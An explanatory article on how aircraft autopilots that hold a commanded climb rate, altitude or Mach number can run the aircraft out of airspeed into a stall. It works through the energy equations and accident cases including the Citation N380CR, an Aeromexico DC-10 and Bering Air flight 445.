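# Automation that follows a commanded target past safe operating limits: mechanisms, protections and operator understanding

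## Targets, modes and operating limits: the background

An automatic controller holds some quantity at a target value chosen by a person or another computer. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, cruise control for the speed of a car, and an aircraft's autopilot for heading, altitude and rate of climb, among other things. Usually the controller can reach its target without nearing any limit. Problems arise when holding the target uses up something that the controller does not account for. For example, an autopilot commanded to climb faster than the engines can support may keep raising the nose until the wing stalls, even though every part is working correctly. Any system that pursues a target can have this fault, including software agents, but it is best documented in aviation.

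### The feedback loop

The simplest example is a turn, such as the one described in *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The pilot turns a knob to select a heading of 270°, due west. The autopilot reads the aircraft's present heading and bank angle, calculates how far and in which direction to turn, and selects a bank angle, usually 30° or less. Electric actuators called servos then move the control surfaces.

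Suppose the aircraft starts on 240°. The target is 270°, the measurement is 240°, the error is 30° to the right, and the correction is a bank to the right. A moment later the loop runs again with a measurement of 245° and an error of 25°. As the error shrinks the bank shrinks with it, and the wings come level as the nose reaches 270°. If a gust then knocks the aircraft round to 267°, there is a new error of 3° and a small bank to remove it. Stripped to the minimum, the rule is one line:

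commanded bank = K × (target heading − measured heading), capped at 30°

K is a number the designer picks to make the response brisk or gentle. Real autopilots have more terms, but the structure is the same.

A designer put the bank limit in that line, so the command never exceeds 30° however large the error. The line has no term for fuel, so an aircraft with full tanks and one with ten minutes of fuel left get the same command for the same error. The FAA tells pilots that in heading mode the autopilot will fly the selected heading "until fuel starvation". Any route the pilot has programmed into the navigation computer also has no effect in this mode, because it is not an input either.

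In any controller, if nothing in the loop measures a limit and nothing caps the output to respect it, the distance to that limit has no effect on the command. The limit affects the loop only after the aircraft has reached it and stopped responding normally. Even then, it enters the loop only as error, which the controller tries to reduce by correcting further.

### The edges of the envelope

A system's operating envelope is the range of states in which it can operate safely. For an aircraft, the important variables are speed, load and the angle at which the wing meets the air. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which advises manufacturers on certifying the autopilots of airliners and other large aircraft, distinguishes two envelopes. The normal flight envelope covers the altitudes and speeds that the manufacturer defines for routine flying. The limit flight envelope is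 the outermost and corresponds to the greatest loads that engineers expect the structure to meet in service.

The upper speed limit of the normal envelope is the maximum operating speed, VMO, or the equivalent Mach number, MMO, which expresses the limit as a fraction of the speed of sound. According to the FAA, small and brief excursions beyond this limit are not unsafe in themselves. For larger excursions, past certification programmes have rated a failure as hazardous if it takes the aircraft halfway from VMO to the highest speed demonstrated in test dives, and as catastrophic if it takes the aircraft past that dive speed.

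The margin for error is smaller at the slow end of the speed range. Instructors teach students to fly at "minimum controllable airspeed", which the FAA (2024) defines as the speed at which any further increase in angle of attack or load, or any reduction in power, causes an immediate stall. Certification programmes have treated a stall as hazardous even if the crew recovers, and as catastrophic if the crew cannot keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

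### Why a wing stalls

Air flowing past a wing pushes on it. The part of that push at right angles to the airflow is lift, which holds the aircraft up, and the part along the airflow is drag, which holds it back. Both depend heavily on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

People easily confuse angle of attack with pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) advises pilots to compare where the aeroplane is pointing with where it is moving. In a climb with the nose 5° up, the flight path also slopes upwards, so the angle of attack is small. In slow level flight at the same pitch, the aeroplane is moving horizontally, so the angle of attack is high.

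Raising the angle of attack increases both lift and drag up to a critical angle. Past that angle, the air separates from the wing's upper surface and the wing loses lift, which is called a stall. The FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness* attributes stalls to exceeding the critical angle, not to a lack of airspeed. The critical angle is constant for a given wing in a given configuration, and the wing will stall there at any speed. A steep bank, a sudden manoeuvre or a gust can therefore stall an aircraft "at any airspeed and any attitude", in the words of a teaching page from Florida International University (FIU).

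So why does everyone talk about stalling speed? The standard lift equation shows the connection:

L = ½ρV²SC

Here L is lift, ρ is the density of the air, V is airspeed, S is the wing's area, and C is a coefficient that rises with angle of attack until the critical angle and then falls. In steady level flight the lift has to equal the weight. An aircraft that slows to half its speed gets only a quarter of the lift at the same angle, so it needs four times the coefficient, and the only way to get that without changing the shape of the wing is to increase the angle of attack. Slow down far enough and the required coefficient exceeds the most that the wing can give. Solving for the speed at which this happens gives

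V(stall) = √(2nW / ρSC(max))

where W is the weight and n is the load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, which is 1 in level flight. Take an aircraft that stalls at 100 knots. Load it 20% heavier and it stalls at about 110 knots. Put it into a 60° banked turn at constant altitude, where n is 2, and it stalls at about 141 knots. The critical angle is the same in all these cases. Only the speed has moved. Flaps change the wing's shape and so change the stalling speed as well, and ice does too, in the wrong direction and without anyone selecting it.

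Airspeed is an indirect measure of how close an aircraft is to a stall, and it works well enough in ordinary flying. The CAA says that pilots who keep to the speeds in the aircraft's handbook will have an angle of attack below the critical value, and that the risk of an accidental stall is fairly low within normal operating limits. But pilots need to know the aircraft's weight to infer the angle from the speed. Aviation Today (1999) complained that pilots of most modern aircraft had no display of the angle and had to work it out from airspeed, even though sensors fed it to the aircraft's computers and to the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column as a stall approaches.

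### What each automatic function does

On many aircraft, a pilot can use the autopilot, the flight director or the autothrottle without the others. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to control pitch, roll and usually yaw, the side-to-side swing of the nose. The flight director computes how the aircraft should move to reach the target and shows this as command bars on the attitude display, which either the pilot or the autopilot can follow. A pilot who follows the bars accurately by hand will take the aircraft to the same place the autopilot would have, whether or not that is safe. The autothrottle, also called autothrust, sets engine thrust.

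Automatic trim adjusts the tail, or a small surface on it, so that the aircraft stays in its present attitude without steady force on the controls. If a pilot pushes or pulls on the controls while the autopilot is holding altitude, the autopilot trims in the opposite direction. The FAA warns pilots never to "help" an autopilot in this way, because some autopilots have responded by trimming all the way to the stop, and "in more than a few events" the result was a total loss of control and a crash.

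The control loop follows a target in the same way whether the pilot sets it with a knob or it comes from the flight management system, a navigation computer that stores the route and sends steering and speed commands.

### Two controls for two tasks

In the vertical plane, a pilot manages the flight path (altitude or rate of climb) and the speed. The two controls are pitch, through the elevator on the tail, and thrust, through the throttle. Each control affects both flight path and speed, and pilots have long argued over which control to use for which. *Energy management*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), recounts that some pilots believe the throttle controls airspeed and the elevator controls altitude. The popular training maxim "pitch for airspeed and power for altitude" reverses these roles.

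The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* rejects both versions. It says that the throttle sets how much total energy the aircraft gains or loses, the elevator divides that energy between height and speed, and neither control governs height or speed alone. In its example, an aircraft has sunk below the correct path to the runway. If the aircraft is also slow, it is short of energy and needs thrust. If it is fast, it already has the energy, and the pilot should pull the nose up to trade speed for height. Because the right correction depends on speed as well as altitude error, a pilot who looks only at altitude error, or a control loop that measures only altitude, can make the wrong one.

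The elevator can control an aircraft's path or its speed but, as the FAA reminds pilots, not both at once. Whichever one it does not control depends on thrust. An autopilot handles this through modes, which are settings that determine which target it pursues and which control it uses.

| Mode | Target | Control used | Quantity left free | What thrust has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | A rate of climb or descent | Pitch | Airspeed | Vary to hold the speed |
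| Altitude hold | A constant altitude | Pitch | Airspeed | Vary to hold the speed |
| Flight level change | An airspeed, during a climb or descent | Pitch | Rate of climb or descent | Stay at a climb or descent setting |

Airspeed is "free" here in the sense that the elevator does not control it. An autothrottle in its speed mode adjusts thrust to hold the selected airspeed, and in normal conditions the elevator and autothrottle together manage path and speed well. In most light aircraft, the pilot adjusts the thrust by hand. In either case, if the target requires more than full power can provide, thrust can no longer hold the speed, but the elevator continues to hold the path. The FAA notes that in vertical speed mode, selecting a rate beyond the aircraft's performance or flying without an autothrottle can lead to speeds that are too low or too high.

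Flight level change mode protects much better against a stall, but it has a different weakness. If thrust falls short, the aircraft keeps its speed and climbs slowly or not at all, so it may not clear a ridge ahead.

The roles of elevator and thrust can also change during flight. Suppose an aircraft climbs in flight level change mode towards 10,000 feet. As it nears that height, the autopilot automatically switches to altitude capture, a short transitional mode that levels the aircraft off, and then to altitude hold. The elevator, which was controlling speed, now controls altitude, so thrust has to control speed. Under the FAA's guidance, the autothrottle should therefore switch from a fixed thrust setting to speed mode at that moment. Without an autothrottle, the pilot has to adjust thrust to hold speed. Details differ between manufacturers, so a mode with a familiar name may behave differently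 in another aircraft.

### From the target to the accident

A bad target does not lead straight to a crash. Several layers of protection can come between, roughly in this order:

1. Target limiting keeps an unsafe value out of the loop in the first place. An autothrottle that caps its speed target at VMO is an example.
2. Speed protection, within the autopilot or autothrottle, changes what the automation is doing when the speed nears a limit.
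3. Warnings tell the crew that a limit is close, by sound, by display or by shaking the control column.
4. Automatic disconnection switches the autopilot off and leaves the flying to the pilot.
5. Envelope protection, in the flight controls, resists or blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside its envelope, whether they come from the pilot or the autopilot.
6. The operator notices the problem and acts.

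These layers don't always act in this order, since a warning often comes before any automatic action, and many aircraft lack some of them. A light aircraft may have only a stall warning and a pilot. US rules for large aircraft require some means of keeping the speed within an acceptable margin of the normal envelope while the automation is in use, but the FAA accepts several ways of doing this. The system may alert the crew and then correct the speed, or alert the crew and disconnect. It may also alert the crew and continue in the same mode, if the manufacturer can show that the alert comes early enough for the pilot to deal with the problem.

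The requirement reflects the FAA's view that a crew's attention to the airspeed display is not enough on its own to prevent dangerous speed excursions while the automation is flying, and that standard stall and overspeed warnings do not always come in time. In 2014, the FAA also acknowledged that many systems then in service had no provision for avoiding such excursions, and that some would stay engaged until the aircraft had slowed to stall speed.

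## How a commanded climb rate can lead to a stall

To climb, an aircraft uses the thrust left over after overcoming drag. If this excess thrust is too small to sustain the climb rate selected in vertical speed mode, the aircraft loses airspeed.

### The energy balance

An aircraft of weight W, at height h and true airspeed V, has potential energy Wh and kinetic energy ½(W/g)V², where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). The engines add energy at a rate of TV, where T is thrust, and the drag D removes it at a rate of DV. The remainder goes into height or speed:

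(T − D)V = Wc + (W/g)V(dV/dt)

Here c is the rate of climb and dV/dt is the rate at which the speed changes. Dividing through by WV and rearranging gives

dV/dt = g[(T − D)/W − c/V]

(T − D)/W is the spare thrust as a fraction of the weight, and c/V is the slope of the flight path in a shallow climb. The aircraft behaves like a car at full throttle. If the engine can hold the car's speed on a gradient of at most 4.5% and the road rises at 5.6%, the car slows down.

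Put the same percentages into an aircraft. It is flying at 90 m/s (175 knots), its spare thrust is 0.045 of its weight, and the pilot has commanded a climb of 5 m/s, about 1,000 ft/min. Then c/V is 0.0556, and

dV/dt = 9.81 × (0.045 − 0.0556) ≈ −0.10 m/s²

The aircraft loses about 12 knots a minute. The spare thrust would have supported a climb of 0.045 × 90 = 4.05 m/s, or about 800 ft/min, at constant speed, so the command is only 200 ft/min too high. An autopilot could in principle calculate this maximum climb rate and limit the command to it, but a basic vertical speed mode does not.

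### Why the loss accelerates

The aircraft loses 12 knots a minute only at first. As V falls, c/V grows, because the same climb rate at a lower speed means a steeper path. Even if thrust and drag stay constant, the aircraft is losing 20 knots a minute at 80 m/s and 30 knots a minute at 70 m/s. It loses the first 10 m/s in about 75 seconds and the next 10 m/s in about 47 seconds.

In this simplified version, the two terms balance at 111 m/s. Above that speed, the aircraft would accelerate with the same thrust and commanded climb rate. Whether 1,000 ft/min is a safe target therefore depends on the aircraft's speed when the pilot selects it, and a difference of a few knots can determine whether the speed recovers or keeps falling.

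Drag makes this worse. One part of drag comes from pushing the airframe through the air and grows with the square of the speed. The other part comes from making lift and grows as the aircraft slows and its angle of attack rises. Total drag is lowest at the speed where the two parts are equal. Below that speed, flying slower takes more thrust. Pilots call this range the region of reversed command, or the back of the drag curve.

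Suppose the minimum-drag speed in the example is 90 m/s, and drag at that speed is one-fifteenth of the weight. At 72 m/s, the standard drag formula gives 10% more drag. Spare thrust falls from 0.045 to 0.038 of the weight, and the aircraft loses 36 knots a minute instead of the 28 it would lose if drag were constant. A pilot who notices the speed loss at this point has a harder problem than when the climb rate was selected, because the aircraft may no longer be able to sustain a climb rate that it could sustain at 90 m/s.

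Altitude works on the other term. Jet engines produce less thrust in thinner air, and a modest loss of total thrust takes away a large share of the spare thrust. In the example, the total thrust is about 0.112 of the weight. Take away a fifth of it and the spare thrust halves, from 0.045 to 0.023, which cuts the sustainable climb at 90 m/s from 800 ft/min to about 400. A pilot can select a perfectly safe climb rate at 20,000 feet, touch nothing, and have an unsafe one at 35,000. (Altitude hold is the case where c is zero. The speed can still run down there if drag exceeds thrust, as it can when ice builds up on the wings.)

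### The Citation over Coventry

On 31 December 2013, the owner of N380CR, a Cessna Citation CJ2+ business jet, was flying it from Leeds Bradford to Majorca with one passenger. He had flown 3,900 hours, 600 of them on this type. He planned to cruise at 43,000 feet, close to the aircraft's ceiling of 45,000 feet. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reconstructed the climb from a recorder that Cessna had installed for troubleshooting, and published the results in *Cessna 525A Citation CJ2+, N380CR* (2015).

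The pilot climbed in vertical speed mode with the engines at maximum continuous thrust. He began at 2,000 ft/min and lowered the rate in steps as the air thinned. The last column of the table lists speeds interpolated between the climb speeds in Cessna's manual.

| Time | Altitude (ft) | Climb rate (ft/min) | Indicated airspeed (knots) | Recommended speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:53:43 | 35,600 | 1,750, falling to 1,400 | 180 | 178 |
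| 10:56:41 | 39,500 | reduced to 1,000 | 158 | 162 |
| 10:57:38 | about 41,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 156 |
| 10:59:17 | 42,000 | reduced to 500 | 128 | 153 |
| 11:00:08 | 42,600 | 500 | 117 | 151 |

At 39,500 feet, the aircraft was still within a few knots of the recommended speed. Three and a half minutes later it stalled.

The pilot noticed that the speed was lower than he expected and halved the climb rate to 500 ft/min, which he thought from experience would get him to 43,000 feet without trouble. At the recommended speed he would probably have been right, since Cessna's climb table gives a rate of about 640 ft/min for a similar aircraft arriving at that height. But he was 25 knots below that speed, and over the next 50 seconds the aircraft lost speed at 12 or 13 knots a minute, about as fast as before he intervened.

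The energy equation can be used to estimate how little spare thrust the aircraft had left. *Air Facts Journal*, a magazine for pilots, converts the recorded speeds to Mach 0.46 when the pilot reduced the climb rate and Mach 0.43 at the stall. At the outside air temperature, that is a drop of about 9 m/s in 51 seconds, or 0.17 m/s². With this deceleration and the climb rate, the equation gives a spare thrust of between zero and 1% of the weight, enough for a steady climb of 250 ft/min at most. The estimate is rough because the Mach numbers are rounded, but it fits the magazine's advice that a pilot this far below climb speed may have to select a climb rate of zero, or even a slight descent, to regain speed.

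Between 42,000 and 43,000 feet, the pilot looked down at a tablet on the empty right-hand seat to compare the wind with the forecast. He thought he had looked away for a second or two. He heard a click, and the aircraft pitched down and rolled to the right.

The pilot got no stall warning before the upset because the vane that measures angle of attack had stuck. The CJ2+ has only one such vane, on the side of the fuselage, and it feeds both the stick shaker and the low-speed markers on the airspeed display. The stick shaker should activate when the angle reaches 87% of the stalling angle. For about the last 45 seconds before the upset, the recorded value stayed at 61% while the speed fell and the nose rose. The AAIB found a displaced seal inside the vane's housing, which had probably let in moisture that froze. The aircraft's computers treated the reading as valid, so no fault light came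 on.

The markers on the display were wrong for the same reason. A green circle that marks 1.3 times the stalling speed was at 122 knots, close to the aircraft's actual 117, and a red bar warning of an impending stall was well below, at 100. With the angle of attack at the stick shaker's threshold, the circle would have been at 141 and the bar at 122. At a glance, the markers would have looked fairly normal, although the airspeed was unusually low and the nose was 11.5° up.

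Shortly before the stall, the flight path sloped upwards by only about 1°. Nearly all of that 11.5° was angle of attack.

The aircraft rolled 57° to the right in four seconds. The autopilot disengages automatically beyond 45° of roll, which probably explains the click. The aircraft then rolled to the left and back, and made five complete rolls to the right. The pilot partially recovered, then lost control again. The aircraft descended more than 15,000 feet in 46 seconds, and the pull-out reached 4.48 g, exceeding the design limit of 3.6 g and buckling ribs in both wings. The pilot regained control once he could see the horizon and landed at Leeds Bradford. He, his passenger and the dogs were unhurt.

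Besides silencing the stall warning, the stuck vane may have kept the autopilot from disconnecting. According to *Air Facts Journal*, the autopilot would normally disconnect and stop trimming when the warning activated, about five knots before the stall. The aircraft would still be flying, and the pilot would only need to keep the wings level and push gently forward. Without the warning, the magazine argues, the autopilot kept trimming the nose up until the wing had stalled. The recorder did not store the trim position, so this is an inference, but the pilot did find the trim fully nose-up after he regained control.

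The Citation pilot told investigators that he used vertical speed mode because in flight level change mode, which holds speed, the aircraft "hunted in pitch", meaning the nose kept rising and falling. This is a common complaint. James Albright, a pilot who writes commentaries on accidents, says that flight level change mode in his Gulfstream G450 can pitch up into a 5,000 ft/min climb where 500 would do. When he resorts to vertical speed mode, he takes off his watch and holds it, so that the nuisance reminds him what he is doing. Albright criticizes the Citation pilot, who in his view relied on a marker meant for landing approaches and then looked away when he already knew he was slow.

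The AAIB was more lenient. The flight manual did not prohibit climbing in vertical speed mode, and none of the manuals supplied with the aircraft mentioned the risk of selecting a rate that the engines could not support. The AAIB concluded that the pilot could not make an informed decision about the mode, and listed his choice of it as one of four causes, along with the distraction, the uncorrected roll and the failed stall warning.

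### A stall that felt like a bad engine

The frozen vane does not fully explain the Citation's stall. Another crew had stalled a much larger aircraft in the same way 34 years earlier, even though its stall warning was working.

On 11 November 1979, an Aeromexico DC-10 with 311 people on board was climbing over Luxembourg towards 31,000 feet. It had left Frankfurt at its maximum take-off weight, which reduced the spare thrust term in the energy equation because that term is divided by weight. The flight recorder data in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *In-flight upset, Aeromexico, DC-10-30, XA-DUH, over Luxembourg, Europe, November 11, 1979* (1979), clearly illustrate the equation. For just over four minutes, the aircraft climbed at a steady 1,200 ft/min while its indicated airspeed fell from 318 to 226 knots and its pitch rose from 4.5° to 11°.

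Based on those speeds converted to true airspeed, the flight path steepened only slightly, from about 1.5° to 1.9°. The rest of the pitch change raised the angle of attack from about 3° to 9°. The engines had been at the autothrottle's limit for several minutes. The NTSB noted that the autopilot's circuits contained no limit on angle of attack, so the autopilot kept raising the nose.

The crew recalled that the autopilot was in an airspeed mode, not vertical speed mode, and that they had also set 320 knots on the autothrottle. The DC-10 was designed to prevent that combination, since the autopilot and the autothrottle cannot both control airspeed. The NTSB thought the crew had probably begun the climb, or meant to, with the autopilot holding airspeed and the autothrottle holding climb thrust. While dialling in 320 knots, the captain may then have pulled the speed knob as well as turning it,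 on purpose or by accident. That would have switched the autothrottle to holding speed, and the autopilot would then have changed automatically from airspeed mode to vertical speed mode. The panel in front of each pilot would have shown the change, and the NTSB could not explain why neither noticed.

If this reconstruction is right, nobody chose the target of 1,200 ft/min. On the DC-10, the vertical speed selector follows the aircraft's rate of climb while the autopilot is holding airspeed, so switching to vertical speed mode makes the current rate the target. The engines could presumably sustain that rate low in the climb, when the autopilot captured it, but they could not sustain it at 29,000 feet.

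The autothrottle's speed mode was designed to hold a minimum safe speed even if the pilot selected a lower one. The NTSB described it as providing protection against a stall at all times, but it could maintain speed only by adding thrust, and the engines were already at maximum thrust.

The aircraft then began to vibrate. When a wing nears its stall, disturbed air coming off it shakes the airframe, an effect pilots call buffet. The vibration grew stronger within seconds, and the crew decided that the No. 3 engine was failing. They reduced its power and then shut it down. This removed up to a third of the thrust from an aircraft that already had too little, and left the remaining thrust uneven. The DC-10 stalled at 29,800 feet.

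Tests after the flight showed that the stick shaker worked, and the NTSB concluded that it must have activated. The crew may have taken this warning, which should have been unmistakable, as further evidence of a bad engine. It shook only the captain's control column, and it did so while the autopilot was flying and the crew believed that the autopilot was holding a safe speed. They took about a minute to recognise the stall, and the aircraft had lost some 11,000 feet by the time they recovered.

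The crew restarted the engine, found nothing wrong with it, and continued across the Atlantic to Miami. Maintenance staff there discovered that about four feet of each outboard elevator was missing, broken off by the buffet.

The aircraft's recorded minimum speed was about 176 knots, well below the stalling speed. The exact margin is less certain than the rest of the account because the NTSB gave the calculated stalling speed as 222 knots in its history of the flight and 203 knots in its analysis.

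The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew's failure to follow the standard climb procedure and watch their instruments. That is fair but incomplete. The manufacturer's manual specified climbing in a mode that holds speed, but the NTSB also wrote that some airlines allowed climbs in vertical speed mode, and it wanted the DC-10 to have a stall warning that crews could see or hear as well as feel.

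### Half a minute at Goa

Both of those aircraft were at high altitude, where engines produce less thrust, and both took minutes to lose too much speed. A commanded climb rate can also lead to a stall at low altitude and in less time. On 6 February 2017, an Azur Air Boeing 757 nearly stalled below 3,000 feet, just after taking off from Goa for Rostov-on-Don. It was carrying 232 passengers and seven crew and weighed 113.5 tonnes, according to FlightGlobal, against a maximum of 115.9.

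AeroInside's *Azur B752 at Goa on Feb 6th 2017* (2018) summarises the findings of Rosaviatsia, the Russian aviation authority. At 888 feet above the ground, as the engines went from take-off to climb thrust, the pitch mode changed to vertical speed. Rosaviatsia thought the first officer had most likely selected it by accident. The mode went back to flight level change after a second and a half. About three seconds later, one of the crew engaged the autopilot, and the pitch mode changed to vertical speed again, for reasons investigators never established.

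The commanded climb rate was 3,700 ft/min because the aircraft was climbing that fast at the time. Rosaviatsia calculated that it could sustain at most 1,600 ft/min in that configuration.

These figures are enough to test the energy equation. The airspeed was 195 knots, about 100 m/s, and at this height indicated and true airspeed are close enough to treat as equal. At that speed, a sustainable climb of 1,600 ft/min means spare thrust of 0.081 of the weight, but a climb of 3,700 ft/min needs 0.187. The shortfall slows the aircraft by about 1 m/s², or two knots every second, ten times the rate in the first worked example. If the spare thrust stays constant, the speed should fall to 134 knots in about 23 seconds.

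The stall warning activated at 134 knots, as the aircraft climbed through 2,777 feet with its nose 29.4° up. At the commanded rate, the aircraft would have taken around 25 seconds to reach that altitude after the autopilot engaged. This is good agreement for a one-line equation that includes almost no aerodynamics.

This time the warning worked and the captain understood it. He disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose to slightly below the horizon, which put the aircraft into a descent of 3,800 ft/min from under 3,000 feet, and then added thrust. Rosaviatsia inferred that the crew had not called out the mode changes or checked what the autopilot was doing.

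### Holding a speed instead

The usual advice after accidents like these is to climb in a mode that holds speed. McDonnell Douglas already told DC-10 crews to do so, and *Air Facts Journal* reports the same recommendation from the Citation's manufacturer and training organisations. In terms of the energy equation, the autopilot keeps dV/dt at zero by adjusting pitch, and the climb rate becomes whatever the spare thrust allows:

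c = V(T − D)/W

None of the three aircraft would have lost speed as it did if the autopilot had been holding a sensible speed in this mode.

But speed is only an indirect measure of angle of attack, which becomes a problem when the speed target is a Mach number. Autopilots commonly switch from holding an indicated airspeed to a Mach number at around 30,000 feet. As the aircraft climbs at a constant Mach number, the dynamic pressure on the wing falls in proportion to the outside air pressure, and the indicated airspeed falls too.

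The Citation's recommended climb, for example, amounts to a constant Mach 0.55 above 30,000 feet. In the manual's table, that means 181 knots at 35,000 feet but only 142 at 45,000. Outside pressure drops by 38% between those altitudes, so the wing needs a lift coefficient about 60% higher. The angle of attack must therefore increase, while the autopilot's speed error stays at zero.

The AAIB calculated that at 42,500 feet N380CR would have met buffet at 140 knots in a gentle 1.3 g manoeuvre. The recommended climb speed of Mach 0.55 is about 151 knots at that altitude, which leaves some margin. If the pilot had selected Mach 0.50, the airspeed would have been about 165 knots at 35,000 feet, which looks safe, but only about 137 knots at 42,500 feet. That is too slow to make the same manoeuvre without buffet, even though the autopilot would have been in the recommended mode and exactly on target.

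The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes an incident of this kind in *Operational event involving a Boeing 737, VH-VUR, near Renmark, South Australia* (2015). On 7 November 2014, a Virgin Australia crew was climbing out of Adelaide for Brisbane. The automation correctly held a constant Mach number, but that number was too low for the crew's intended cruise altitude, and the margin shrank as they climbed.

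Nearly two years earlier, in January 2013, another 737, VH-VUZ, had slowed to 201 knots near Launceston in Tasmania, about 6 knots below its minimum manoeuvre speed, the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin for turning. In *Operational event involving a Boeing 737, VH-VUZ, near Launceston, Tasmania* (2014), the ATSB stressed that crews need to keep watching both the autopilot's mode and the aircraft's energy. The airline began requiring its pilots to announce every mode change aloud, which would help a crew that had ended up in the wrong mode but would do less for a crew like VH-VUR's, which was in the right mode with the wrong number selected.

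## How holding altitude can hide a growing loss of margin

An aircraft in altitude hold can run out of speed just as one climbing at a commanded rate can, but the problem is easier to miss. As the speed falls, the autopilot keeps raising the nose to maintain lift, so the altimeter stays at the assigned altitude. A controller watching the aircraft's altitude on radar sees nothing wrong either.

### The loop in level flight

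In level flight, the aircraft slows whenever drag exceeds thrust. The pilot may have reduced power and forgotten to restore it, or ice, flaps or a turn may have added drag. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The speed drops slightly, and lift falls below the weight.
2. The aircraft starts to sink. The autopilot measures an altitude error of a few feet and raises the nose.
3. The angle of attack increases, lift equals weight again, and the altitude error disappears.
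4. Below the minimum-drag speed, total drag rises, so the aircraft loses speed faster.

These steps blend into one smooth motion, and the altimeter barely moves. Because lift has to equal weight throughout, the required lift coefficient grows as 1/V². An aircraft that slows from 118 to 99 knots needs a lift coefficient (118/99)² = 1.42 times as high. The table shows the effect for an aircraft that stalls at 84 knots in level flight.

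| Altitude (ft) | Airspeed (knots) | Share of the maximum lift coefficient in use |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 126 | 44% |
| 4,000 | 118 | 51% |
| 4,000 | 110 | 58% |
| 4,000 | 99 | 72% |
| 4,000 | 90 | 87% |
| 4,000 | 84 | 100% |

Slowing by 19 knots from 118 uses up 21 points of the wing's capacity. The next 15 knots use up the remaining 28.

The airspeed and attitude displays do show the problem. In level flight, each degree the nose rises adds a degree of angle of attack. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, an online account of a 1997 accident involving that twin turboprop, also describes an earlier crew who noticed in time. They were cruising at 25,000 feet near Tallahassee in April 1995 when the speed fell from 180 to 140 knots and the nose rose to 5°. They could see only a trace of ice on the wing, but they switched on the de-icing system and the speed recovered.

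### Bering Air flight 445

On 6 February 2025, a Cessna 208B Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, was carrying nine passengers from Unalakleet to Nome in Alaska. Its only pilot used the autopilot for almost the whole 43-minute flight. The autopilot controlled pitch and roll, and the pilot set the engine power. The NTSB's *In-Flight Loss of Control and Impact with Pack Ice* (2026) reconstructs the flight from a memory card in the avionics.

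At 15:12, Nome Airport closed both runways for de-icing, which it expected to take 10 to 15 minutes. The controller told the pilot, who was descending from 8,000 feet, and suggested he could "slow down a little bit". The pilot cut the power from 688 to 290 horsepower, and the speed began to fall from 160 knots. At about the same time, the aircraft entered icing more severe than forecast. The cloud contained supercooled large droplets, which stay liquid below freezing and turn to ice on the airframe. The handbook prohibited flight in such conditions, but the pilot probably did not know he was in them.

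The autopilot levelled the aircraft at 6,000 feet and changed to altitude hold, and the speed fell to 110 knots. This time the pilot noticed and added about 50 horsepower, and the speed recovered to 126 knots. He then descended towards 4,000 feet in vertical speed mode.

At 15:18:16 he reduced the power again, to between 265 and 290 horsepower. When the autopilot levelled off at 4,000 feet a little over a minute later, the speed had fallen to 118 knots. The autopilot changed to altitude hold as designed, and the nose rose from near level to about 9° up. At 15:19:35, the speed fell to 99 knots and the autopilot disconnected.

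The NTSB concluded that the pilot had failed to increase power as the aircraft levelled off, possibly because he was managing the de-icing system and preparing for the approach. The recorded power did rise gradually, from about 290 to between 350 and 400 horsepower, but the energy equation helps to explain why that was not enough. A descending aircraft gets some of its power from losing height. This one had averaged at least 600 ft/min on the way down from 6,000 feet, which at roughly 9,500 lb supplied about 170 horsepower. The aircraft lost that contribution when it levelled off, and the engine made up at most 110 horsepower of it.

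How quickly the speed fell is less certain. The NTSB places the disconnection 11 to 15 seconds after the level-off in its timeline, but about 30 seconds after it in its analysis. Drag exceeded thrust by 7% to 9% of the aircraft's weight if the shorter timing is correct, or by about 3% if the longer one is.

The low airspeed awareness system disconnected the autopilot. Caravans have this system if they have this type of ice protection, in which fluid seeps through porous panels on the leading edges. At 97.5 knots, give or take 2.2, the system simultaneously sounds an intermittent horn, flashes an amber and white light, and disengages the autopilot. It measures airspeed, not angle of attack, but in icing it serves as the aircraft's certified stall warning.

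A fixed speed threshold leaves less margin above the stall when the aircraft is heavy. Flight 445 took off at about 9,798 lb, 991 lb over its limit for flight in icing and 736 lb over the limit for other flights. The pilot had recorded 1,000 lb of fuel, while the avionics showed 1,464 lb. Seven of the 35 flight legs that the NTSB reviewed from a ten-day period were overweight. The handbook gives a level stalling speed of 78 knots at maximum weight, and the excess weight added about 6 knots. When the autopilot disconnected at 99 knots, the margin was therefore about 15 knots instead of 21. In a 30° banked turn, it would have been about 9 knots.

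Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the aircraft was at 89 knots and sinking at 2,000 ft/min, and the pilot had pulled the nose up to between 10° and 12°. At that speed and descent rate, the aircraft's path sloped down by about 12°, so the nose was pointing more than 20° above the direction of travel, and the wing stalled. The speed fell to about 70 knots and the aircraft rolled left. The last data point, at 2,100 feet, shows a 64° bank and a descent of 7,800 ft/min. The aircraft hit pack ice 12 miles offshore, killing all ten people on board.

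The FAA advises pilots to reduce the angle of attack in this situation. Nobody knows why this pilot did the opposite, because the aircraft had no cockpit voice or image recorder. The NTSB thought he had probably not recognised the low speed in time. A pilot who notices only that the aircraft is sinking below its assigned height has an obvious reason to raise the nose, but whether that happened on this flight is speculation.

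Ice contributed less to the stall than one might expect from the weather. The NTSB compared the recorded data with a simulation of an ice-free Caravan and found that the angle of attack was only about 0.5° higher than in the simulation, which is consistent with minor ice on unprotected surfaces. The wing also reached the maximum lift of an ice-free wing before it stalled.

In its probable cause statement, the NTSB cited the pilot's inadequate airspeed management due to workload and degraded awareness, his improper inputs before and during the stall, and the excess weight. It listed Bering Air's safety management and the FAA's oversight of the company as contributing factors. It did not cite the autopilot, which it found had operated properly throughout, but it noted that automation can make an aircraft's state less apparent to the pilot.

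### Hidden roll and hidden trim

After an automatic disconnection, the pilot has to fly the aircraft from whatever state it is in. On flight 445, the nose was high, the speed was falling and the stall was 11 seconds away. The autopilot may also have been masking a roll, or it may have trimmed the aircraft for too low a speed.

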